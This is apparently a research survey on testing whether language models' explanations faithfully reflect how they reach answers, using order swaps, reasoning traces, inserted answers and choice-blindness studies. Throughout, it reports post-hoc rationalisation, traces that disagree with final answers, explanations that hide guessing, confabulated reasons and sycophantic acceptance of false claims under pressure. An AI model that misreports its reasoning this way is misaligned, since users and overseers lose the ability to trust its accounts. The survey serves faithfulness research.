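Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether the joint model's answers and explanations were connected. When they added random noise to the numerical representation of the input, answers and explanations both stayed stable at low noise levels and broke down at about the same higher level. They also hid the input words that most affected the answer and retrained the model, which damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. They present both results as necessary conditions for faithfulness, not proof of it. That caution seems right, since a model that rationalised would probably pass the noise test too. It would write its explanation after the answer, and noise that garbled the question and the answer would leave little to base an explanation on.

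### One model, two orders

In a more recent comparison from the carmaker Li Auto, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a driving action from a camera picture. They call the explanation-first order "think-then-act" and the answer-first order "decide-then-explain". In the navigation task, the car has to find its way around an underground car park using signs and floor markings, and a typical answer is "turn right".

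Training in each order gives the model different practice. With $x$ for the picture and instructions, $r$ for the reference explanation and $a$ for the correct action, the quantities that training minimises are

$$\text{explanation-first:}\quad -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{answer-first:}\quad -\log p(a \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, a)$$

Only the answer-first model is trained to choose an action directly from the picture. The explanation-first model always learns to choose with a reference explanation in its input. Lin and colleagues warn that their two models therefore differ in training as well as in the order of writing, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order.

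Testing each model in both orders separates the effect of training from that of order. The table arranges Lin and colleagues' navigation scores (F1, in per cent) by model and order.

| Training | Tested explanation-first | Tested answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-first | 72.14 | Not reported |
| Answer-first | Not reported | 74.50 |
| Half of each | 71.71 | 74.04 |

Lin and colleagues announce a run in which a model trained to explain first has to answer first, which would fill the empty cell in the first row. They say it tests whether the benefit depends on retraining, but they give no score for it, so it can't support any conclusion.

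The model with mixed training is the best substitute. Its two scores come from the same weights and differ by 2.33 points, nearly the same as the 2.36-point gap between the separately trained models. Separate training therefore doesn't seem necessary to explain the gap. However, the mixed model was trained on each order with a separate prompt, so it may have learned to respond differently to each.

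Lin and colleagues also swapped the order by changing only the prompt on two video models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1. Both models were more accurate when they answered first on all three benchmarks, by between 1.1 and 4.1 points. This was true even for Video-R1, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to strengthen its multi-step reasoning, so answering first presumably went against its training. The accuracy figures don't show how many answers changed, and unreadable explanation-first outputs could account for part of the difference.

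Training on explanations can affect a model's answers even if it writes the answer first. The answer-first driving model scored 74.50, compared with 73.49 for a model trained without explanations. Its explanations came too late to influence its answers during the test, so Lin and colleagues attribute the extra point to what the model learned from explanations in training. They found a similar pattern for a simulated robot arm, which completed 62.0% of its tasks without explanations, 67.1% when it explained first and 69.2% when it answered first, although the 62.0% comes from another group's work and is less comparable. An answer-first run can show what a model answers before it writes any reasons, but not what it would have answered if it had never been trained on explanations.

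The size and even the direction of the order effect may depend on the training material. When Lin and colleagues rewrote the training explanations to leave out irrelevant scenery and generic safety advice, the explanation-first score rose from 72.14 to 73.85. This closed most of the gap with the answer-first model, which had trained on the original explanations. Explaining first helped a weaker version of the driving model, which scored 68.89 with explanations and 63.73 without them.

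### What the driving model took from its explanations

Lin and colleagues tested directly whether the explanation-first model's answers depended on its explanations. They replaced every explanation with the same text, which described a right-turn exit sign and concluded that the car should turn right. The navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. The model evidently followed the text even when the picture contradicted it, so its explanations were causally faithful.

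Lin and colleagues then tried a subtler change, keeping the model's own description of the scene and reversing only the direction words, for example changing "turn left" to "turn right". The score fell to 16.80. They say this rules out simple copying of direction words and shows that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning.

The reversal doesn't rule out copying, because it also changes the decision stated at the end of each explanation. A model that ignored the description of the scene and copied that last line would fail in the same way. The result shows that the answer depends on the explanation's conclusion, but not that it depends on the reasons given. To test the reasons, one could change the description of the sign and remove the line that states the decision.

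The dependence also varied by task. In a second task, where the model had to plot a path towards a target such as a parked car, replacing the explanation raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

Mixed training weakened the dependence. Lin and colleagues measured how much the explanation raised the log-probability of the correct action, compared with meaningless padding $\tilde r$ of the same length:

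$$c_r = \log p(a \mid x, r) - \log p(a \mid x, \tilde r)$$

On navigation, when both models explained first, the average was 1.81 for the model trained only to explain first and 0.31 for the mixed model. If the logarithms are natural, the explanation typically multiplied the probability of the correct action by about 6 in the first model and 1.4 in the second. Their scores were still almost the same, at 72.14 and 71.71. Mixed training makes swapping the order a cleaner test, but it can also produce a model whose explanations affect its answers much less, so results from the mixed model may not apply to the original one.

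Researchers who can train their own models should start every version from the same checkpoint, use the same examples and fill in every cell of the table. Those who can only prompt a finished model should report any order that its training is known to have favoured, because a drop in accuracy in the other order may be due to the model's unfamiliarity with the format.

### Reasoning before a visible answer

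Reasoning models write a long private trace before their visible reply. If $h$ is the trace, an answer-first reply from such a model has the form

$$p(h, a, r \mid x) = p(h \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, h)\; p(r \mid x, h, a)$$

The answer comes before the visible explanation $r$ but after the trace, so the model has not answered first in the sense that the order swap requires.

A private reasoning trace can make the comparison between the two orders misleading. Suppose a model tracks a coin through several flips in its trace. It will probably give the right answer whether the visible explanation comes first or second. The high agreement between orders could be mistaken for evidence that written steps made no difference, when the model may have relied on steps in the trace both times. An explanation that follows the answer also isn't necessarily a rationalisation, since it could accurately summarise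 the trace.

Open models usually mark the trace with a pair of tags in the raw output, so it is easy to check for. If an interface removes the trace but reports the number of tokens generated, a count far above the length of the visible reply shows that the model produced one. The difference can be large, as in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where Qwen3-8B used about 9,500 tokens per response on a set of competition maths problems. A long pause before the first visible word is weaker evidence, because a busy server can also cause one.

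Some models have a setting that turns the trace off, and the same checks show whether the setting worked. With an open model, the experimenter can also write the beginning of the response. Yang and colleagues started the response with a closed trace containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and let the model continue from there.

Closing the trace doesn't guarantee that the answer comes next, because the model can write a visible derivation first, even when the trace is empty. Yang and colleagues describe such a derivation as part of a typical response. The prompt therefore also has to ask for the answer first, and the experimenter has to check that the visible text starts with it. Filling in the opening words "The answer is" for the model leaves it less room to reason first.

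Skipping the trace changes the order, but it can also make a model's answers more sensitive to misleading hints. Yang and colleagues gave models such hints, including a remark that most students had chosen A, and measured how often the answer changed. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, skipping the trace nearly doubled the inconsistency score. An experiment that skips the trace only in the answer-first condition would mix this effect with the effect of order. It is better to skip the trace in both conditions, then run both again with the trace on if the effect of private reasoning is also of interest.

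The doubling may be overstated. For each question, Yang and colleagues take the disagreement between runs with and without a hint, subtract the disagreement between repeat runs without a hint, and set negative results to zero. Random variation then pushes the average above zero even if the hint has no effect. This bias will be larger for answers given without a trace if those answers vary more, as seems likely.

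Asking a model to reason less can't replace turning reasoning off, because the model still has plenty of room to work out an answer. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a token budget, the trace's share of the response fell from 78% to 33%. The models also became less likely to mention the hints that had influenced them.

If the reasoning trace can't be turned off, the order swap can only show whether the *visible* explanation affects an answer that follows private reasoning, not what the model would answer without writing anything. An experimenter can still change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change that affected the answer, or measure how well a reader of the explanation predicts the model's other answers. If the full trace is readable and editable, it can serve as the explanation-first text, and the experimenter can alter it to see whether the answer changes.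 A provider's summary of the trace can't be used this way, because the model didn't use the summary to answer.

### Comparing the trace with the displayed explanation

Researchers can also compare a readable trace directly with the explanation that the user sees. Yang and colleagues did this for eight open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

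They counted a response as self-disagreement if the trace reached one answer and the visible reply gave another. In one example, the trace reached 70 but the final answer was 777. They counted a response as post-hoc rationalisation if the answers matched but the visible explanation did not fit the reasoning in the trace. For instance, one trace included a comment that the computed result was not among the options, perhaps because of a typo, but the visible reply presented option A as correct without any doubt.

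The two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, had self-disagreement rates above 30%. Post-hoc rationalisation appeared in all eight models. These results show that a displayed explanation can't substitute for the trace, even when both come from the same response.

However, the rates do not apply to ordinary responses, because Yang and colleagues calculated them only for cases where the model's answer had changed between two settings or in response to a hint. Such cases probably include more guessing. Their definition of post-hoc rationalisation is also broad. It would include a model that solved a problem by trial and error and then displayed a tidy proof, which would differ from the trace without hiding anything important. The example with the missing option is more serious because the explanation hides the fact that the model was guessing.

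The trace is also an imperfect standard. When a trace arrives at 70 but the model answers 777, something other than the trace's conclusion determined the answer. An explanation that matched the trace would then be wrong about what led to 777.

All these checks assume that the private reasoning is text. But *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything in between. OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

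### Models that fill in text out of order

Masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks, break the link between where an answer appears and when the model writes it. At each step, the network looks at the whole row and predicts a token for every blank. The usual decoding procedure keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks out the rest. If $\sigma(i)$ is the position that the model fills at step $i$, one token at a time, the new token comes from

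$$p\bigl(y_{\sigma(i)} \mid x,\, y_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, y_{\sigma(i-1)}\bigr)$$

The answer can therefore depend on whatever part of the explanation the model has already settled, from none of it to all of it.

Yu and colleagues measured the consequences with 1,000 arithmetic problems whose numbers they had hidden in long passages of irrelevant text. They compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, and tested LLaDA when forced to generate text from left to right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

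| Model and writing order | Explanation requested first | Answer requested first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, left to right | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |

Qwen lost about two thirds of its accuracy when it had to answer first, while LLaDA lost about a sixth. LLaDA's ability to delay the answer explains part of its advantage, since forcing it to write from left to right cut its answer-first accuracy by another ten points. Even then, it lost only about a quarter of its accuracy, so other differences between the models must matter too. LLaDA also started from a lower score, so it had less accuracy to lose.

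When LLaDA could write in any order, its answers came later on harder arithmetic problems, and most of the delay appeared once the problems included multiplication. The model fixed the answer at about step 13 for $X+Y-Z$ but at about step 63 for $(X+Y)\times Z$. When it had to write from left to right, the answer came between steps 10 and 13 in every case. A single "answer-first" condition therefore contained some problems where LLaDA answered early and others where it answered near the end.

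A late answer was not necessarily well reasoned. On the 109 hardest problems, LLaDA did not answer until about step 203, yet it solved only one. The delay shows that the model had low confidence in its answer, and the text it wrote in the meantime almost never led to a correct one.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, asking for the answer first cut accuracy in relative terms by about 4% for LLaDA, 46% for Dream-7B and 67% for Qwen. Dream-7B is a diffusion model that its developers built from a left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it inherited some of its sensitivity to order from that model.

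The reverse mismatch can also occur, with the answer printed last but fixed before most of the reasoning, as Yeom and colleagues found on competition maths. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of LLaDA-8B's responses that fit this pattern from 15.9% to 24.5%, while its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%. An experimenter who classified these responses by the prompt would have labelled them all explanation-first.

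The token limit mattered even more. On competition maths problems, LLaDA-8B typically wrote 77% of its reasoning after it had fixed the answer when the limit was 512 tokens, but only 2% when it was 1,024. A token limit can cut off a left-to-right model's response, but in LLaDA it can apparently reverse the order of the answer and the reasoning.

### Controlling the order directly

The remedy is to record when the model fixes each token and to classify every response by that record. The experimenter can also control the order through the decoding procedure. This allows a cleaner swap than a left-to-right model does, because the prompt, the weights and the printed layout can all stay the same.

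Yeom and colleagues allowed LLaDA-8B to fix tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. With room for 512 tokens, the share of answer-first responses on the competition problems fell from 73.9% to zero, and accuracy rose by 8.1 percentage points. With room for 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, but the model wrote most of its reasoning before the answer even without this limit.

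On GSM8K, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that the model had settled on early and 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This suggests that early answers caused some of the errors. But the restriction also changes the order of the reasoning tokens, and problems that a model answers early may differ in other ways.

A second experiment delayed only the answer. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into four-option questions and gave the model 280 positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer. They kept the answer position blank until step 140, about halfway through. As a control, they instead blocked a single reasoning position that the model would have filled at about the same time as the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

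| Model | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying a reasoning token did. For LLaDA-8B, it corrected 4.5% of the answers and made 1.2% wrong. The gain could come from the content of the reasoning or from the extra computation the network performs before it settles the answer, but it can't come from a change in the prompt or from delaying just any token. To separate the effect of the content from that of the computation, the experimenter would have to change the reasoning text while keeping the delay the same.

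LLaDA-8B fixed its answer about 23% of the way through generating an ordinary response to a competition problem, but only 2% of the way through when the answer had a reserved position. For Dream-7B, the figures were 42% and 0.7%. The comparison is loose because the problems also differed. Even so, a template with a reserved answer field may lead a diffusion model to answer before it explains, wherever the field appears in the response.

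## Asking a model to explain an answer it was given

In the given-answer condition, the experimenter picks the answer, whereas in an order swap the model picks its own in both runs. If the model defends an assigned answer as well as its own, it can evidently write a good explanation for an answer that the stated reasons did not produce. This result affects how much weight a good explanation deserves, but it is much weaker evidence about where the model's ordinary answers come from.

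### Choosing the answer

The experiment needs to start with an answer-only run, repeated several times per question, to measure how often the model gives each answer. The experimenter then picks an answer $a^*$, adds it to the context and asks for an explanation with the same wording as in the answer-first condition. The model may explain $a^*$, object to it or change to another answer. The experimenter should count all three outcomes, not only the explanations.

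When a model answers first and then explains, its answer depends on the question. Its explanations for "yes" may then cite different evidence from its explanations for "no" because the questions contained different evidence. Assigning $a^*$ by coin toss makes the answer independent of the question. If each question also appears once with each answer, any consistent difference between the two sets of explanations comes from the answer.

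| Fixed answer | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The model's own | The effect of the procedure itself, since the answer is the same as in the answer-first condition |
| The opposite of the model's own | Whether the explanation follows the answer against the model's preference |
| The correct one | On questions the model gets wrong, whether a true answer is easier to explain than the model's own |
| A random one | The effect of the answer alone, with no link to the model's preference or to the truth |

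With more than two options there is no single opposite, and the model's second most frequent answer is the nearest equivalent.

An experiment that uses only two-option questions the model gets right can't separate the effect of an answer being the model's own from the effect of it being correct. On those questions the opposite answer is always wrong, so a weaker explanation for it may only mean that wrong answers are harder to defend. On questions the model gets wrong, the opposite answer is correct. If explanations are better for the model's own answer on both kinds of question, it matters whether the answer is the model's own. If the advantage switches to the opposite answer on questions the model gets wrong, correctness is the likelier cause.

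### Presenting the answer

The experimenter can write the answer into the model's own turn, so that the context looks like an ordinary answer-first run. If $a^*$ is the answer the model would have given anyway, the context can be identical to that of an ordinary run, token for token. Alternatively, the user can tell the model that it chose $a^*$, which adds a claim that may be false and a hint about what the user expects. The experimenter can also attribute the answer to another model or a person in the prompt. This attribution can be true, but the model then argues for someone else's answer instead of making a claim about its own reasons.

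Comparing an answer in the model's own turn with the same answer attributed to someone else isolates the effect of apparent authorship. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this effect on answers but not explanations. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second turn, the model read advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed, disagreed or was blanked out, and could then change its answer. Its first answer either stayed visible in its own turn or was replaced with "xx".

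Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. In a further experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The rates were then 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. Showing the answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer appeared to be Gemma's own.

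The gap between 13.1% and 32.5% is partly due to random sampling. Kumaran and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, so a model that can't see its first answer may sample a different one. But this randomness applies equally when the answer belongs to another model, and in that case the gap disappeared.

In a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the inserted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was not just copying. A model given a plainly wrong answer will therefore often correct it instead of explaining it.

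On harder questions, the model may come to favour the answer it is asked to explain. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an inserted answer may have a similar effect. If it does, the experimenter may no longer be collecting what they intended, a defence of an answer the model rejects. Asking for a fresh answer after the explanation, in a separate copy of the conversation, would show how often this happens.

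Where a text appears in the conversation may affect a model's judgement of it more than a statement about who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated code more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn, especially if they had in fact written it. Adding a sentence that named the author made little difference.

### Explanations that fit both answers

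After a model has explained both an answer and its opposite, we can compare the two explanations. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 explained why a hotel review might be genuine and why it might be fake. Both explanations cited the review's heavy use of positive language. Each is plausible alone, but the reason they share can't explain why the model would choose one label over the other.

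Zhao and Daumé argue from this that an explanation should speak against the alternative as well as for the answer. On their view, an explanation that supports both an answer $a$ and its negation $\neg a$ has not said why the model chose $a$, so it can't be faithful. They call their measure PEX, for prediction-explanation consistency. In the notation used so far, with $r$ for the explanation, it is

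$$C(r) = \log \frac{p(r \mid x, a)}{p(r \mid x, \neg a)}$$

This compares how likely the model is to write the same explanation after being given each answer. A score of zero means that the explanation is equally likely with either answer, and a negative score means that it fits the opposite answer better. Bayes' rule turns the measure into a difference between two log-odds:

$$C(r) = \log \frac{p(a \mid x, r)}{p(\neg a \mid x, r)} - \log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(\neg a \mid x)}$$

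The second form measures how far the explanation moves the model towards $a$. Zhao and Daumé used this form in their experiments because the probability of a long text is hard to estimate well and depends on its length. They put the explanation before the answer and measured the change in the answer's log-odds. The two forms can give different scores because their prompts differ.

They tested three models on genuine and fake reviews of hotels and products, after fine-tuning each model to label the reviews. Scores below zero were very common:

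| Model | Explanations scoring below zero |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.7% |

Zhao and Daumé classify all of these explanations as inconsistent and therefore unfaithful. The scores probably do not support such a strong conclusion.

One difficulty is that the review stays in the context. If the explanation accurately points to evidence in the review that the model had already taken into account, the model's output should barely change and the score should be near zero. Zhao and Daumé require a score above 2 to call an explanation consistent, so an accurate explanation could easily fail.

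The score also depends on the model's starting confidence. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives "genuine" a probability of 99.9% without the explanation and 98% with it. With natural logarithms, the score is about −3.0, even though the model still strongly favours "genuine". The models were fine-tuned to label reviews without any analysis in the prompt, so adding almost any text might reduce their confidence. Inserting an explanation written for a different review would show how much of the drop comes from the format. Prompt wording affects the scores too. When Zhao and Daumé ranked explanations using different prompt versions, the rankings agreed only moderately in most cases.

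PEX seems to track something useful. Training the models to prefer high-scoring explanations raised the average score by 1.8 to 6.6 points, and a second model that learned from the new explanations became better at predicting the original model's labels. Even so, PEX is better for comparing sets of explanations than for identifying an individual explanation as unfaithful.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

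Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. In the original experiment (Johansson et al., 2005), people chose between two faces, noticed only 13% of secret swaps at the time, and gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a version with fifteen language models.

Each model read two chatbot responses, chose the better one and gave its reasons. The user's next message differed by condition. The table shows the case where the model chose B.

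| Condition | The user's next message | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Calmly states that the model preferred A and asks why A is stronger | Whether the model accepts a false report of its choice |
| Pressure | Says that A is much better and asks the model to reconsider | Whether the model gives way to the user's opinion |
| Control | States that the model preferred B, in the same words as the misattribution | The effect of asking again, without a false claim |

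In one case, DeepSeek-V3 said it chose B because B tried to move the conversation towards practical steps, and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the misattribution, it gave A as its choice, praised A for directly addressing the user's request, and said that B introduced a confusing tangent. The second explanation is as fluent as the first but contradicts it on almost every point.

That exchange was unusual, since nine of the fifteen models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of trials and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. The first two models are excluded from that figure because a coding error had added the false report to their pressure condition. Models were more likely to accept a misattribution when their original preference was weak.

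The low rates under misattribution don't show that the models were monitoring their own choices, since the original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. Wu tested this by having the models state only a letter in the first turn. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate then rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four models altogether, but six continued to catch nearly every false report. Wu concludes that some models mainly compare the user's claim with their earlier text. They may instead have noticed the mismatch in both versions but gone along with the user more readily when there were no written reasons to contradict.

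These rates create a problem for anyone who wants explanations of the opposite answer. At an acceptance rate of 1.5%, 200 trials yield three explanations. A higher rate yields more, but they come disproportionately from questions on which the model had little preference, where it is easiest to argue either way. Replacing the original choice in the model's own turn and leaving out the old reasons would avoid the contradiction and keep more of the questions.

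It also helps to check which option an explanation describes. Wu did this in a version of the experiment with 50 people, who noticed 9% of the swaps. Some who reported nothing wrong gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. A model could likewise name the assigned answer but give reasons that fit the other one, and counting only how often the model accepts the assigned answer would miss this.

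### Explaining a secret choice

In Wu's experiment, the model had made a real choice before the user misreported it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) studied a case in which no particular choice existed before the model had to report one. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The user later asked which option the model had chosen.

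The text up to that question was the same in every run, including the word "DONE", which the experimenter's program supplied. A standard language model with fixed weights computes the same internal state from the same text, so its state at that point was the same in every run. If one run then produced option 3 and another produced option 7, the difference arose when the program sampled the answer.

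Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose answers were spread across the ten options. When the program sampled an option and added it to the conversation, the models kept that option in about 99% of later branches. Their explanations also matched the sampled option. A model that had just produced 7 gave reasons for choosing 7, although in an otherwise identical run it might have given reasons for choosing 3.

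As a control, Shkolnikov stated a choice in the prompt from the start. The models then assigned about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option. Another version also supplied a reason, that option 8 was even-numbered, and the models cited it in their explanations. Asking the models for their reasons could therefore elicit a reason they had been given.

In this control, the models could retrieve the reason as text because it was written in the prompt. The result therefore does not establish that a model could report a reason that existed only in its internal state. The even number also did not cause the choice, since Shkolnikov had set both, so the models repeated a reason they had been given rather than correctly describing a process that led to the answer.

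The explanations from the main condition can't be accounts of why the model chose 7 *in that run*, because no such fact existed before the sampling. They might still have correctly described the model's general tendencies. If a model often picks 7 because 7 seems random, "it seemed random" could explain why 7 was likely, but not why the model picked it over 3 this time. Shkolnikov also asked for a sentence of the form "I chose index N because", which makes the option easy to check but provides little evidence about the quality of the reason.

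### Whether models recognise inserted answers

If a model can tell that it did not write an answer that appears in its own turn, asking it to explain that answer no longer imitates the answer-first condition well. Lindsey (2025) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The user showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. The experimenter forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and the user then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

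A model could reach that verdict by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply. To test whether the model also drew on its earlier internal state, the experimenter added a pattern of activity representing "bread" to the network before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its intended reply, and in the examples it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply, during the user's question, did not have a similar effect.

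So the models' judgement about whether they had meant a word depended partly on what the network had represented before the word appeared. This is some evidence against the view that everything a model says about its own outputs comes from rereading them. The invented reason was still false, because the experimenter had inserted both the word and the matching pattern. Lindsey found the effect most clearly in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

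Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested longer insertions without changing the network's activity. They used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, either as a piece of reasoning, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply.

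When asked directly whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on the type. It never flagged text it had written itself. With stronger prompting it recognised 95% of the inserted reasoning, so the lower figures underestimate what the model can detect.

Recognising an insertion and rejecting its conclusion were fairly separate behaviours. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

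| Inserted text | Recognised it but followed it | Did not recognise it but moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In one example, the inserted reply favoured blockbusters, but when the user asked for a final answer, the model chose indie games without commenting on the earlier text. An experimenter checking only for objections would count this as a success, even though the model had dropped the assigned answer. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether the model recognised the insertion, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

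When models were asked to continue a conversation containing replaced text, they almost never commented on it, so a lack of comments is weak evidence that an insertion went unnoticed. A better test is to ask the model about the insertion in a separate copy of the conversation, after collecting the explanation, so that the question can't affect the explanation. Inserting only a letter or a short label gives the model less style to recognise than a full sentence. An insertion that agrees with the model's preference is a useful comparison because it removes the conflict while keeping the procedure the same.

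### What a fluent defence can show

Suppose that a model writes a fluent explanation for 98% of its own answers and 96% of assigned ones. Let $F$ mean that an explanation is fluent and $D$ that it correctly describes what led to the answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\neg D \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}$$

If the two percentages are reasonable estimates of $P(F \mid D)$ and $P(F \mid \neg D)$, the first factor on the right is about 1.02. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the explanation is accurate should raise it to about 50.5% on finding it fluent, so fluency is practically no evidence of faithfulness.

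The experiment doesn't change the other factor, $P(D)/P(\neg D)$. It doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary explanations are accurate. A debater who can argue either side of a motion may still have good reasons for a private opinion and be able to state them. We can infer from the assigned answers that the ordinary explanations are rationalisations only if we assume that the model explains assigned answers and its own answers in the same way, which the experiment was meant to test.

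Two papers support the point about fluency in other settings. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that coherent reasons for an observed choice do not necessarily identify what produced it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reaches a similar view of the explanations that six models gave for their judgements after learning the truth.

Readers can nevertheless find such explanations persuasive. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people difficult exam problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Adding another model's argument for the answer raised the share of answers that people accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.9% to 75.0%, and the reported precision implies that acceptance of wrong ones rose from about 53% to 58%.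 The arguments therefore carried some information about whether an answer was correct, but they could not be reports of how the first model reached it, because a different model wrote them.

The unnatural context of the given-answer condition is one of several features that limit how far its results apply to ordinary explanations. A model's own turn rarely contains a confident answer that conflicts with everything else the model would say there. Its explanation may reflect how it handles such conflicts, and a model that recognises that the answer was inserted may treat the request as a writing exercise.

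A model may also produce the same text because it is deferring to the user. In Wu's pressure condition, models usually gave up a choice that was still visible earlier in the conversation. Some of this may be a more general sensitivity to contradiction. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. An explanation that follows "you chose A" may therefore come from a model that has accepted the user's claim, has changed its view, or is just being agreeable. Repeating the trial with the answer in the model's own turn, and again with a statement that a coin toss picked it, would help separate these possibilities. The coin toss removes any suggestion that the user believes the answer.

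Assigning an answer that the model would never give creates another problem. If $p(a^* \mid x)$ is close to zero, the answer-first condition will almost never produce an explanation of $a^*$ to compare with the one the model writes when $a^*$ is assigned. A model asked to explain why two plus two is five may write a joke, a correction or nonsense, any of which would reveal little about how it explains the correct answer.

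Using questions on which the model is divided avoids much of this problem. If the model answers A in 60% of answer-only runs and B in 40%, it will also give both answers without being assigned them when it answers before explaining. The experimenter can then compare its explanations for those answers with its explanations for assigned ones. If both sets cite the same evidence and make the same errors, inserting the answer probably had little effect, and the assigned explanations are reasonably representative of ordinary ones on such questions.

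Shkolnikov's argument about the secret choice also applies here. If the model does no hidden reasoning, its internal state just before the answer is the same whether sampling then produces A or B. If its explanations describe the evidence as clearly favouring whichever answer was sampled, they may mention considerations that really influenced the model, but they are wrong that the evidence had settled the matter. An accurate explanation would describe the decision as close. This conclusion applies to the model's ordinary answer-first explanations, with no inserted text and no misleading user, but not to questions on which the model gives the same answer nearly every time.

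## Measuring how far a visible answer shapes the explanation

A model can write a fluent defence of an answer that someone else chose, so fluency is weak evidence of where an explanation came from. The wording may be better evidence, because an answer the model could see while writing probably influenced some of its words. Researchers can estimate that influence by comparing how predictable the words are with and without the answer in the prompt. To test such a measure, they need many explanations that a model definitely wrote to fit an answer fixed in advance. Developers of reasoning models already produce these in bulk as training data.

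### Why developers show models the answer

Many datasets pair questions with verified answers, but few include the reasoning. A developer can have a model attempt each question, keep the explanations that end in the right answer, and train the model on those. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *STaR* that repeating this process eventually stops improving the model, because it gets no training signal from questions it fails.

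Their remedy, which they called rationalization, was a given-answer condition. The model received each failed question again with the correct answer as a hint, and wrote an explanation that led to it. Before training, the researchers removed the hint from the prompt, as if the model had written the explanation unaided. The training explanations therefore came from $p(r \mid x)$ for questions the model could solve and from $p(r \mid x, a^*)$ for those it had failed.

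Including rationalisations in the training data helped more with common-sense questions than with maths. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, scored 68.8% on a set of common-sense questions after training on its own successful explanations, and 72.5% when the training data included rationalisations. On the maths word problems in GSM8K, adding rationalisations raised the score from 10.1% to 10.7%, but took ten more rounds of training. Researchers still use the practice, and the closest baseline in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) is a method that uses the answer to correct a student model's failed attempts.

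This training data is useful for research on rationalisation because the experimenter knows that the answer came first, which is in dispute for an ordinary chain of thought. The experimenter can also remove the answer from the prompt and collect another explanation of the same question. A good measure of rationalisation should separate explanations written with the answer from those written without it, though not perfectly, since a model that can see the answer may still work through the problem properly.

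### Three measures of anchoring

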